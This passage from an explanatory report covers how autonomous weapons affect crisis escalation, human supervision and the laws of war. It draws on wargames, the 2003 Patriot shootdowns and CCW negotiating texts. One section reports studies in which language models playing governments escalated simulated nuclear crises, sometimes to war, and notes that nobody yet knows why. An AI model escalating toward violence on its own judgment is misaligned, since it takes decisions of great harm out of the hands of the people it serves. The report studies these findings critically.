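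Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average picked milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued.

These experiments tested a narrow situation. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, they faced a script instead of an opposing team, and a person flew the drone remotely. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* points out that the findings don't settle how automation affects risk-taking more broadly. More importantly, the drone in the game was the one attacked. If an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat by mistake, the other country would be mourning sailors, and the drone's lack of a crew would do little to calm it.

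Restraint can also encourage more attacks on drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. He accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones.

### What happened after real shootdowns

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 allow an unusually close comparison between the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The difference in response fits the wargames, although the jet was also far more valuable and was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months.

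Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone, worth about $130 million, on June 20, 2019. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump said at the time that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But Trump also said he had called off airstrikes on three sites about ten minutes before they were due, after hearing they might kill 150 people. The loss of a drone therefore brought the two countries much closer to open fighting than any of the four teams in the wargame came.

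Shooting down a crewed aircraft does not always bring retaliation. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969. The United States assembled a large force near Korea but did not attack. Taking a pilot prisoner can also harm diplomacy. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot in 1960, a summit between the two countries collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

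Together, the cases make it likely that a state would react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. They provide little evidence about autonomous weapons, because people were flying or supervising all these aircraft.

### When there is no time to check

During the Cold War, warning systems several times gave false alarms of nuclear attack. The causes included sunlight reflecting off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave officers a little time to check. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that an alarm was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

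Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons will remove the minutes people have to check a warning. They imagine a crisis in which two countries keep swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to evade an attack or fire back, or it may lose the chance to do either. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it may start a battle before anyone can judge the alarm false, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

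Ship defences that fire at incoming missiles already work at this speed. Altmann and Sauer consider them less dangerous because they repeat fixed actions in a fairly predictable setting and wait for something to come at them. A swarm that roams for hours and attacks crewed vehicles has many more opportunities to misread a situation.

The speed of autonomous forces could also change how leaders handle nuclear weapons. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has observed that machine speed can bring a faster defeat as well as a faster victory, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers a government that fears losing a conventional war before it has time to think. Such a government might decide to launch nuclear weapons as soon as it receives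 warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them without asking permission.

Competition makes it harder for one country to slow down alone. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than humans can react. He added that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate.

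RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous weapons caused escalation the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although rivals might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. A single wargame can show that fast weapons could cause accidental escalation, but not how likely that is or whether people controlling the same weapons would have done better.

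Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that even limited use of fully autonomous weapons in combat would leave far less room for de-escalation in a crisis. That may be right, but their use in Ukraine cannot show whether two countries at peace would lose control of a crisis, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war when the weapons appeared.

### When two automated forces meet

Two programs can cause trouble together even if each does what its designers intended. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program kept its price just below the other seller's, at 0.9983 times that price. The other set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied the prices by

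0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27,

so they rose by about 27 percent every time. Starting from $100, about 52 rounds would be enough to pass $23 million.

Autonomous forces could escalate in a loop, with each side's software reacting to the other's. Suppose one side's software sends 1.2 drones for every drone it sees approaching, and the other side's sends 1.1. Each round multiplies the numbers by 1.32, so a small patrol soon becomes a large confrontation. If the second side sent only 0.8, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the confrontation would slowly shrink. Neither side can calculate the multiplier from its own software alone, because it also depends on the other side's.

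Ordinary testing cannot show in advance how opposing autonomous forces will interact. An air force can fly its drones against its best guess at an enemy's software, but the enemy keeps the real version secret and may update it the night before a battle. Altmann and Sauer argue that developers could not foresee every outcome even with more information. Writers cited in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* call a runaway exchange between such forces a "flash war".

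The term "flash war" comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part. Automatic rules suspended trading and stopped the fall. Two hostile armed forces, unlike traders in a market, have no common authority that can halt them all at once.

The comparison with trading has limits, because traders let their programs make enormous numbers of transactions a day, while drones have to travel, run out of fuel and carry few weapons. A commander can also cap how many drones the software may send without approval, which would stop the loop in the drone example after a few rounds. The danger is greatest when forces are already within range of each other, because the first few rounds may then be enough to start a war.

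### Telling a malfunction from an order

In June 2025 the US Navy cut short an experiment after an uncrewed vessel overturned a support boat, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Navy could question its own staff and inspect its own equipment, but if the vessel had overturned a Chinese patrol boat in disputed waters, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American explanation. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that an incident was an accident when software caused it. The software's owner would be reluctant to hand over the code, and a government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was a software accident.

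During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorisation. The Americans could not tell who had approved the attack, and President Kennedy said the United States should destroy the missile sites if more planes came under fire. An autonomous weapon might fire without even a local officer deciding to do so.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises between language models and occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had made the original choice learned that this was an accident, so its opponent could not be sure whether the escalation was deliberate. A commentary on the paper, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that accidents caused more of the nuclear wars than the models' own decisions did. But Payne chose how often accidents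 happened and made all of them escalatory, so the results don't show how often real accidents would lead to war.

The models in that study also played the role of governments and did not steer weapons. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran another crisis game between AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting what the simpler software in a drone would do.

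Governments may also have a reason to make their weapons look hard to stop. Players in RAND's wargame changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) that an automated nuclear threat can be more credible because leaders have given up some of their ability to back down. Their survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public supported this. But a rival that believes the weapons will keep firing by themselves has less reason to hold its own fire while it waits for an explanation.

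### How small risks add up

An error that is very unlikely in one encounter can become likely over many. Let q now be the chance that an encounter between two forces leads to unintended fire, and n the number of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one such incident is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent over 100 encounters and 63 percent over 1,000. Rival aircraft and ships that patrol the same area every day could reach 1,000 encounters within a few years. Cutting q to 0.01 percent would lower the chance over 1,000 encounters to about 10 percent.

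Independence is a strong assumption, because vehicles that run the same software share its faults. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the software has a hidden fault that causes unintended fire in 1 percent of encounters, and that unintended fire never happens without the fault. The average risk per encounter is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 encounters is only about 10 percent. If the fault exists, the force should expect about ten incidents in those 1,000 encounters, and a crisis with 100 encounters in a week has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. A force with a shared fault can therefore look safe for years and then fail repeatedly in a crisis.

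The values of q and n also change with the political situation. In a crisis, commanders may order crews to react faster and set software to do the same, which raises q. They may also ground their drones after a first accident, which lowers n.

Unintended fire also may not lead to war. If 2 percent of incidents did, 1,000 independent encounters at the original error rate would carry a 63 percent chance of unintended fire and a 2 percent chance of war. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that the share leading to war could be smaller when the only loss is a drone, but they don't support the same conclusion when the drone kills someone.

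### Why leaders may hold these weapons back

Horowitz doubts that armed forces will be as reckless as many people warn. They want weapons that work, and leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, so both have reason to reject a weapon that might start a war by mistake. He also cites survey research in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. Such distrust could keep autonomous weapons out of a crisis even if they were ready for use.

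People are not always a reliable safeguard either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recall in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Software that detects threats faster could also give leaders more time to think, as long as they use that time.

Horowitz expects that users will often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually learn what it can do. He thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous. He also expects countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take more risks with automation than countries that feel secure.

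Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers trust software too much. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to follow the algorithm blindly or reject it without good reason than 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

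That is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers and their lives did not depend on the answer. The researchers did not randomly assign military training, so they could not prove that it caused the difference. The experiment also tested people who receive advice, and good judgment about advice cannot help once a weapon selects its own targets.

Countries seem most likely to be cautious with autonomous weapons in peacetime. The US Air Force still requires a person to authorise each shot by its new combat drones, while Russia, which is fighting a war and faces constant jamming, has sent out V2U attack drones with no link to an operator. A country that holds back its autonomous weapons in peacetime might release them in a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous.

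### Hotlines, rules for encounters and marked vehicles

Rivals can reduce some of these risks through confidence-building measures, even if they don't trust each other much. These are arrangements, such as sharing information or giving notice of military movements, that make accidental war less likely. They are usually less formal than arms control treaties.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis so that their leaders could communicate quickly. A hotline cannot interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts three seconds, but it could prevent the next attack if the caller can explain what happened and show that the weapons have stopped. To stop them, the caller's side needs a reliable way to recall its weapons or make them hold fire, and it cannot send that order to a drone without a radio link.

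Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Under that agreement, the two navies notified each other and shared information to avoid misunderstandings, and he thinks it slightly reduced the risk of conflict. Under the new agreement, countries could tell each other about deployments and report malfunctions. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Governments may be reluctant to share details that help a rival improve its weapons.

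Existing rules fit these vehicles badly. According to Breaking Defense, some assume that a vessel has people on lookout around the clock, and others apply only to ships and aircraft with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drew up options ranging from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. He and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then had experts test them in a tabletop exercise set six years in the future, in which a US carrier group supported the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea.

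Countries could also make uncrewed vehicles easier to recognise and predict. Ships already display particular lights and shapes when they cannot manoeuvre normally. An uncrewed boat could display a signal that nobody is on board, and its owner could publish simple rules for its behaviour, such as always turning away when another vessel comes within 500 metres. A boat that kept approaching would then be breaking the published rules, although observers still could not tell whether a person had ordered it to.

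The rules would have drawbacks. A light makes a boat easier to find, and a rival could push the boats out of disputed waters by approaching them. A signal showing whether a weapon needs human approval would be even harder to rely on, because the weapon's owner could change the software without changing the signal. Minimum distances may be more practical, since both sides can check them by radar and they reduce close encounters whatever software the vehicles use.

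Nuclear weapons are a special case because both sides have an obvious interest in avoiding a mistake. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Altmann and Sauer also consider an agreement to limit encounters between swarms or forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that countries with capable swarms would give up so much military advantage, and they prefer a ban on autonomous weapons.

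Altmann and Sauer suggest putting a secure recorder in every relevant weapon to help enforce such a ban. It would store the sensor data and the commands that pass between the weapon and its operator, and an international organisation could examine the encrypted records after a suspected violation. The records might also help a government prove that a malfunction had caused an attack, but only if they reached the other side before it retaliated and its leaders believed that nobody had altered them.

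## What people decide, and whether they can decide in time

Hotlines and secure recorders help only after a weapon has fired. People have many chances to prevent a mistaken attack before then, most of them long before anyone looks at a target. Arguments about keeping a "human in the loop" tend to focus on the last few seconds, when that person may have the least time to think.

### From the factory to the final seconds

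In the earlier example, a loitering munition searches for tanks along a road. Its developers make the first decisions about what it will attack when they choose the training pictures and the detection threshold, which affect how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank on every later mission. The soldier who launches it may know nothing about those choices.

Senior officers then write the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and against what they may use force. The rules might forbid using the drone within two kilometres of a village, or let only a battalion commander send it. For each mission, a planner sets the search area and a time limit, which together largely determine how much civilian traffic the drone will meet. People can be certain of stopping the attack only until launch. After that, a soldier may have to approve the target, or may be able to abort the attack if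 the radio link still works.

Control can be strong at one stage and missing at another. Suppose a planner has watched a road for two days, knows that the residents have left, and sends a drone to search one square kilometre for ten minutes. The planner has a good deal of control over what the drone hits, even if nobody can call it back. A pilot with vague orders to hunt along 30 kilometres of front steers until impact, but must choose a target from what is visible in a few seconds of blurred video.

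Strong human control does not protect civilians by itself, since people can use it to choose a bad target. A Russian drone killed three civilians as it approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and if the *New York Times* investigation is right, people had picked that station as the target.

### Three standards for one drone

Governments and campaigners use three phrases for the human role they want to preserve. To compare them, suppose the tank-hunting drone has no radio link after launch. It searches a five-by-five-kilometre area for 30 minutes and crashes in an empty field if it finds nothing.

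Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility for a weapon requires such control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally want users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and to be able to intervene. The drone fails that test because nobody can stop it after launch, though it might pass with a reliable link and an abort button. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Those rules could allow a drone that targets tanks but not one that targets soldiers.

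The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise all of this judgment before launch, by studying the drone's test results, checking the road and deciding that the risk is acceptable. The drone could therefore comply without a communications link. This flexibility suits defences against fast missiles. But "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, so outsiders would struggle to show that a commander had exercised too little judgment.

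The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and appears in the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). The same drone might meet this standard on a desert road but not on a road at the edge of a town. The phrase does not specify how much control each setting requires, or when. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

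A later draft was more specific. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), paragraph 36 of that draft required a responsible chain of command, limits such as those on target type, area, time and the number of attacks, and an assurance that only a human could change the mission's settings. It also required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The ICRC (2026) described these measures as practical operational guidance. The sample drone has limits on area, time and target type, and it could meet the rule on settings if its software cannot enlarge the box. It would probably fail the deactivation requirement, unless a timer set before launch counts.

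Turkey interpreted the revised wording, "control and human judgment", more loosely. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, its delegate says the phrase does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also holds that paragraph 36 allows autonomous functions within settings that a human has authorised beforehand. The drone could comply under that interpretation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the United States and Russia had removed a provision that would have required a human to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The drone could not have met that requirement, because nobody sees its target.

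The choice of phrase therefore matters less than whether control has to continue after launch. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) similarly treats substance as more important than the choice between two of these phrases, "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

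Even a strict rule that a person must check every target means little if the person has no time to check. Let N be the number of vehicles one person supervises, t the time each decision takes, and T the average time between requests from one vehicle. The share of the person's time that the decisions take up is

load = N × t / T.

If ten vehicles each ask for a decision every 5 minutes and each decision takes 45 seconds, the load is

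10 × 45 / 300 = 1.5.

The operator would need 90 minutes to make an hour's worth of decisions, so he or she would have to either leave a third of the requests unanswered or cut each decision to 30 seconds and work without a pause. When a request goes unanswered, the army misses the target under human approval, whereas under human supervision the attack goes ahead without anyone having checked it.

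Six vehicles bring the load down to 0.9, which looks manageable, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each decision takes exactly t, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator even starts on a request:

wait = load × t / (2 × (1 − load)).

At a load of 0.9 the wait is about 200 seconds, during which a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 1.7 kilometres. With three vehicles the load is 0.45 and the wait falls to about 18 seconds. An army that wants prompt decisions therefore has to leave its operators idle much of the time.

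Deadlines create a separate problem. If a supervised drone gives ten seconds' warning before it attacks, an operator who needs 45 seconds to judge the target cannot properly check it in time, even when supervising only one drone. The load for that drone is only 0.15, so staffing could appear more than sufficient even if the abort button were nearly useless.

Real operators also do more than answer requests. In *FleetScape* (2026), participants looked after 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in a model city centre. They launched drones that had finished charging, rerouted others to cover buildings better, and flew some by hand when necessary. *FleetScape* also tested whether participants understood why a drone had stopped. Operators in an armed force would have similar chores, which would leave them less time to judge targets.

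"Fan-out" is the number of robots one person can supervise at a required standard. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) say that it varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that a universal limit is impractical. They tested what happens when the number of drones changes. Participants watched seven-second clips in which a flock of coloured drones crossed the screen and one disappeared. They then named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

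In the first study, 16 people watched clips of flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the flock size stayed the same or changed by two between clips. These changes hardly affected accuracy, but workload tended to stay high after a small decrease, as if people were still recovering from the larger flock. In the second study, 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24 drones, with larger changes between clips. Accuracy fell when the flock grew by eight or more.

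This suggests that giving a busy operator eight more drones in the middle of a battle could cause mistakes, even if the operator could normally manage the new total. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were online volunteers watching short clips, and software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

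### Trusting the software too much, or too little

An operator who has enough time may still accept whatever the software proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken.

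The experiment with West Point cadets mentioned earlier measured both tendencies. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail before they received advice. For these measurements, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, in which participants could check the right answer for themselves. The cadets abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of 516 trials, and comparable members of the public did so in 9.0 percent of 1,592.

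Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the researchers estimate that cadets would follow wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and members of the public about 18 percent. But cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of the trials compared with 45.1 percent. Some of them may simply have been confident in their first answer.

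The cadets paid attention to how well developers had tested the source of the advice. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the testing had been extensive, and 4.6 percent when told it was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common.

The experiment could not measure failures to act when no alarm sounds, which the weapon's supervisor is especially prone to. Better software may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator whose software is right in 999 of every 1,000 alerts learns to trust it and rarely sees it fail.

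Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer, while all four that found no evidence used experts doing tasks from their own field. The few studies that found bias among experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it. Soldiers have strong reasons to care about the answer, but they also work under pressure that a survey cannot reproduce.

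### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what such pressure can do. In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve each attack, while in automatic mode a human only supervises. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) learning that the engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against a nuclear missile attack. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of mistakes, but Patriot operates lower in the sky, where friendly aircraft also fly.

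In the early hours of March 23, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A British Tornado jet was descending towards its base, and Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men on board the jet.

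The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the aircraft nearby. They also lacked the codes for a second type of identification query, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault its aircrew did not know about.

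Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* places more blame on automation, concluding that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough to cause the shootdown, although other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. The British account describes a crew that chose to fire, which resembles a hurried approval more than a failure to press an abort button. In either case, the person added little to the software's judgment. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and nobody had been negligent.

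As a safeguard, commanders then kept Patriot launchers on standby, even when the batteries were in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so his order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The missile's seeker searched for the false target and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

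Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board decided that the officer had enough information to do so. Hawley regards that finding as hindsight. The safeguard failed because it depended on someone remembering, under pressure, which mode another unit's equipment was in.

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, so two mistaken shootdowns give an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts only 11 attacks by US batteries, and those two mistakes were 18 percent of them. The share was that high because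 real targets were so rare, as in the earlier false-alarm example.

Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper that the Army largely ignored. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an emergency. A general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's experience, officials often considered a weapon under human control as long as somebody was sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

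The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. But he supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people approving each shot would be too slow and could let some missiles through.

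### Limits set before launch

If people supervise badly in a hurry, it may be better to make the important decisions earlier. Limits on place, time and target type still apply when operators are tired or overlook a warning. The Tornado case supports setting such limits in advance. British investigators found that the Patriot software used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Officers could have made that change weeks before the war, instead of relying on a crew that had one minute to decide.

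A planner who limits where a drone searches can often remove far more risk than a hurried operator who checks its targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone's software mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and its search area contains 200 civilian vehicles. It would wrongly flag about ten, and a rushed operator who catches half of the mistakes would still leave five vehicles in danger. If a planner instead confines the drone to a stretch of road with eight civilian vehicles, an average of 0.4 would be in danger, even with nobody approving the attack.

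The planner's advantage lasts only while the planner's information is right. If 60 cars carrying families out of a nearby town turn on to the road after launch, the expected number of vehicles wrongly flagged as targets rises from 0.4 to 3.4, even though the drone is still inside its permitted area, within its time limit and looking for the permitted type of target. An operator who catches half of the mistakes would now be very useful.

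During a mission, a tank crew may start to surrender, an ambulance may stop beside the tank, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. A more accurate detector would not help in these cases, because the tank still matches the target profile. Short missions reduce these risks because less can change in ten minutes than in two hours. The problem is worst for mines, which may explode years after they are laid.

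Limits set beforehand are most convincing for short missions in recently observed places where civilians are unlikely to appear. In a town, they are a poor substitute for a person who can see the target and has enough time to refuse the attack. An army could use both, but a person can check the target shortly before an attack only with a communications link to the vehicle.

One compromise is to give a drone permission to attack that expires. The drone would hunt for targets only while it kept receiving a signal from its operator, and would fly into an empty field if the signal stopped for two minutes. The operator could then call off the attack by ending the signal, but an enemy could also protect its tanks by jamming the link.

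## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war, and who answers for errors

The laws of war bind states, armed groups and the people who fight for them. A drone cannot obey or break these laws, so whoever activates it has to judge beforehand whether its attacks would be lawful. A planner who confines a drone to one stretch of road for ten minutes therefore makes a legal judgement as well as a practical one.

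Lawyers dispute when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and the answer partly determines how far ahead the user must look. If an attack began only when the weapon picked a target, nobody would be in a position to assess it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that starts at activation. In its view, the user must make sure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

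### The three rules at sea and in a town

One loitering munition might search for enemy warships in open sea, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, while another flies over a town looking for enemy fighters.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature and will almost certainly still qualify in an hour, so the planner's judgement at launch should still hold at impact. There are exceptions, such as a warship that has surrendered.

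In towns, some fighters wear no uniform, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the other side is a lawful target during the theft. The two would look the same on camera. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in cases of doubt.

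Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the two. On the open sea, proportionality is hardly an issue when there are no civilians nearby. In a town, the harm depends on who is standing near a fighter at that moment, and it includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. The military advantage also changes with the situation, since killing a sentry may matter a great deal before an assault but very little once the town has fallen.

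Attackers can sometimes weigh several strikes together. An air force that sends loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence network may count what each strike contributes to disabling the network. When a drone hunts unconnected fighters across a town, the strikes share no such objective, so each needs its own justification. Good results on average are not enough if the drone might foreseeably hit a fighter standing in a bread queue.

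The third rule requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must do what they practically can to verify the target, choose weapons that reduce the harm, give a warning if circumstances allow, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For the anti-ship munition, recent pictures of the search area and a timer that disables the weapon might be enough. In the town, a remotely piloted drone might let someone look at the street before attacking. The ICRC thinks the rules may then require the army to use the drone, and that an army cannot excuse itself by saying the weapon it chose was too fast to stop.

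Attacks at sea become harder to justify as civilian traffic increases. Under the Hellscape plan for Taiwan, weapons would attack any ship they found in their area. China plans to carry troops on civilian ships. A ferry carrying soldiers is a military objective because of its use, but an identical ferry carrying civilians is not. Using a weapon that attacks any large ship could therefore be lawful where there is no civilian traffic but unlawful in a busy strait.

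### What a target profile leaves out

A target profile describes sensor readings, so it works best when a legal category matches a physical one. An enemy submarine has a sound and shape that a merchant ship is unlikely to share, but a lorry borrowed by soldiers may look exactly like one carrying a fleeing family. In his 2021 speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, ICRC president Maurer imagined a weapon striking buses over a wide area because they were shaped like troop transports. Developers apparently trained the Zaporizhzhia drone to recognise propane tanks, which look the same whether a petrol station serves army lorries or family cars.

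A profile can also identify the right object and still lead to an unlawful attack. In an AFP interview in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC warned that a munition hunting radars might dive on one mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so the profile would be correct. But the radar's signal does not indicate whether it stands on a bare hill or an airport terminal, and proportionality depends on that. A map of places to avoid would help, unless the radar had moved since the planner drew the map.

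Surrender is particularly hard to recognise because there is no single agreed signal for it. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently. The law forbids attacks on all of them once they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and their status can change within seconds. An army that sent out large numbers of weapons unable to recognise when people are out of the fight might also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

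The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce these judgements to numbers in a profile. That is convincing for simple profiles, but software that learns from examples could plausibly learn to recognise raised hands without a written formula for surrender. Learning why someone is carrying a crate would be much harder, because the video may not show the reason. A person watching the same video might not know either, but could hold fire and ask somebody.

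### Reviewing a weapon whose software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check for specific bans, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so approval for use in the open ocean should not extend to a crowded harbour.

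Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know what triggers it, how darkness or rain affects its sensors and how it reacts to attempts to deceive it. Testing can answer such questions only statistically. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about

3 / n.

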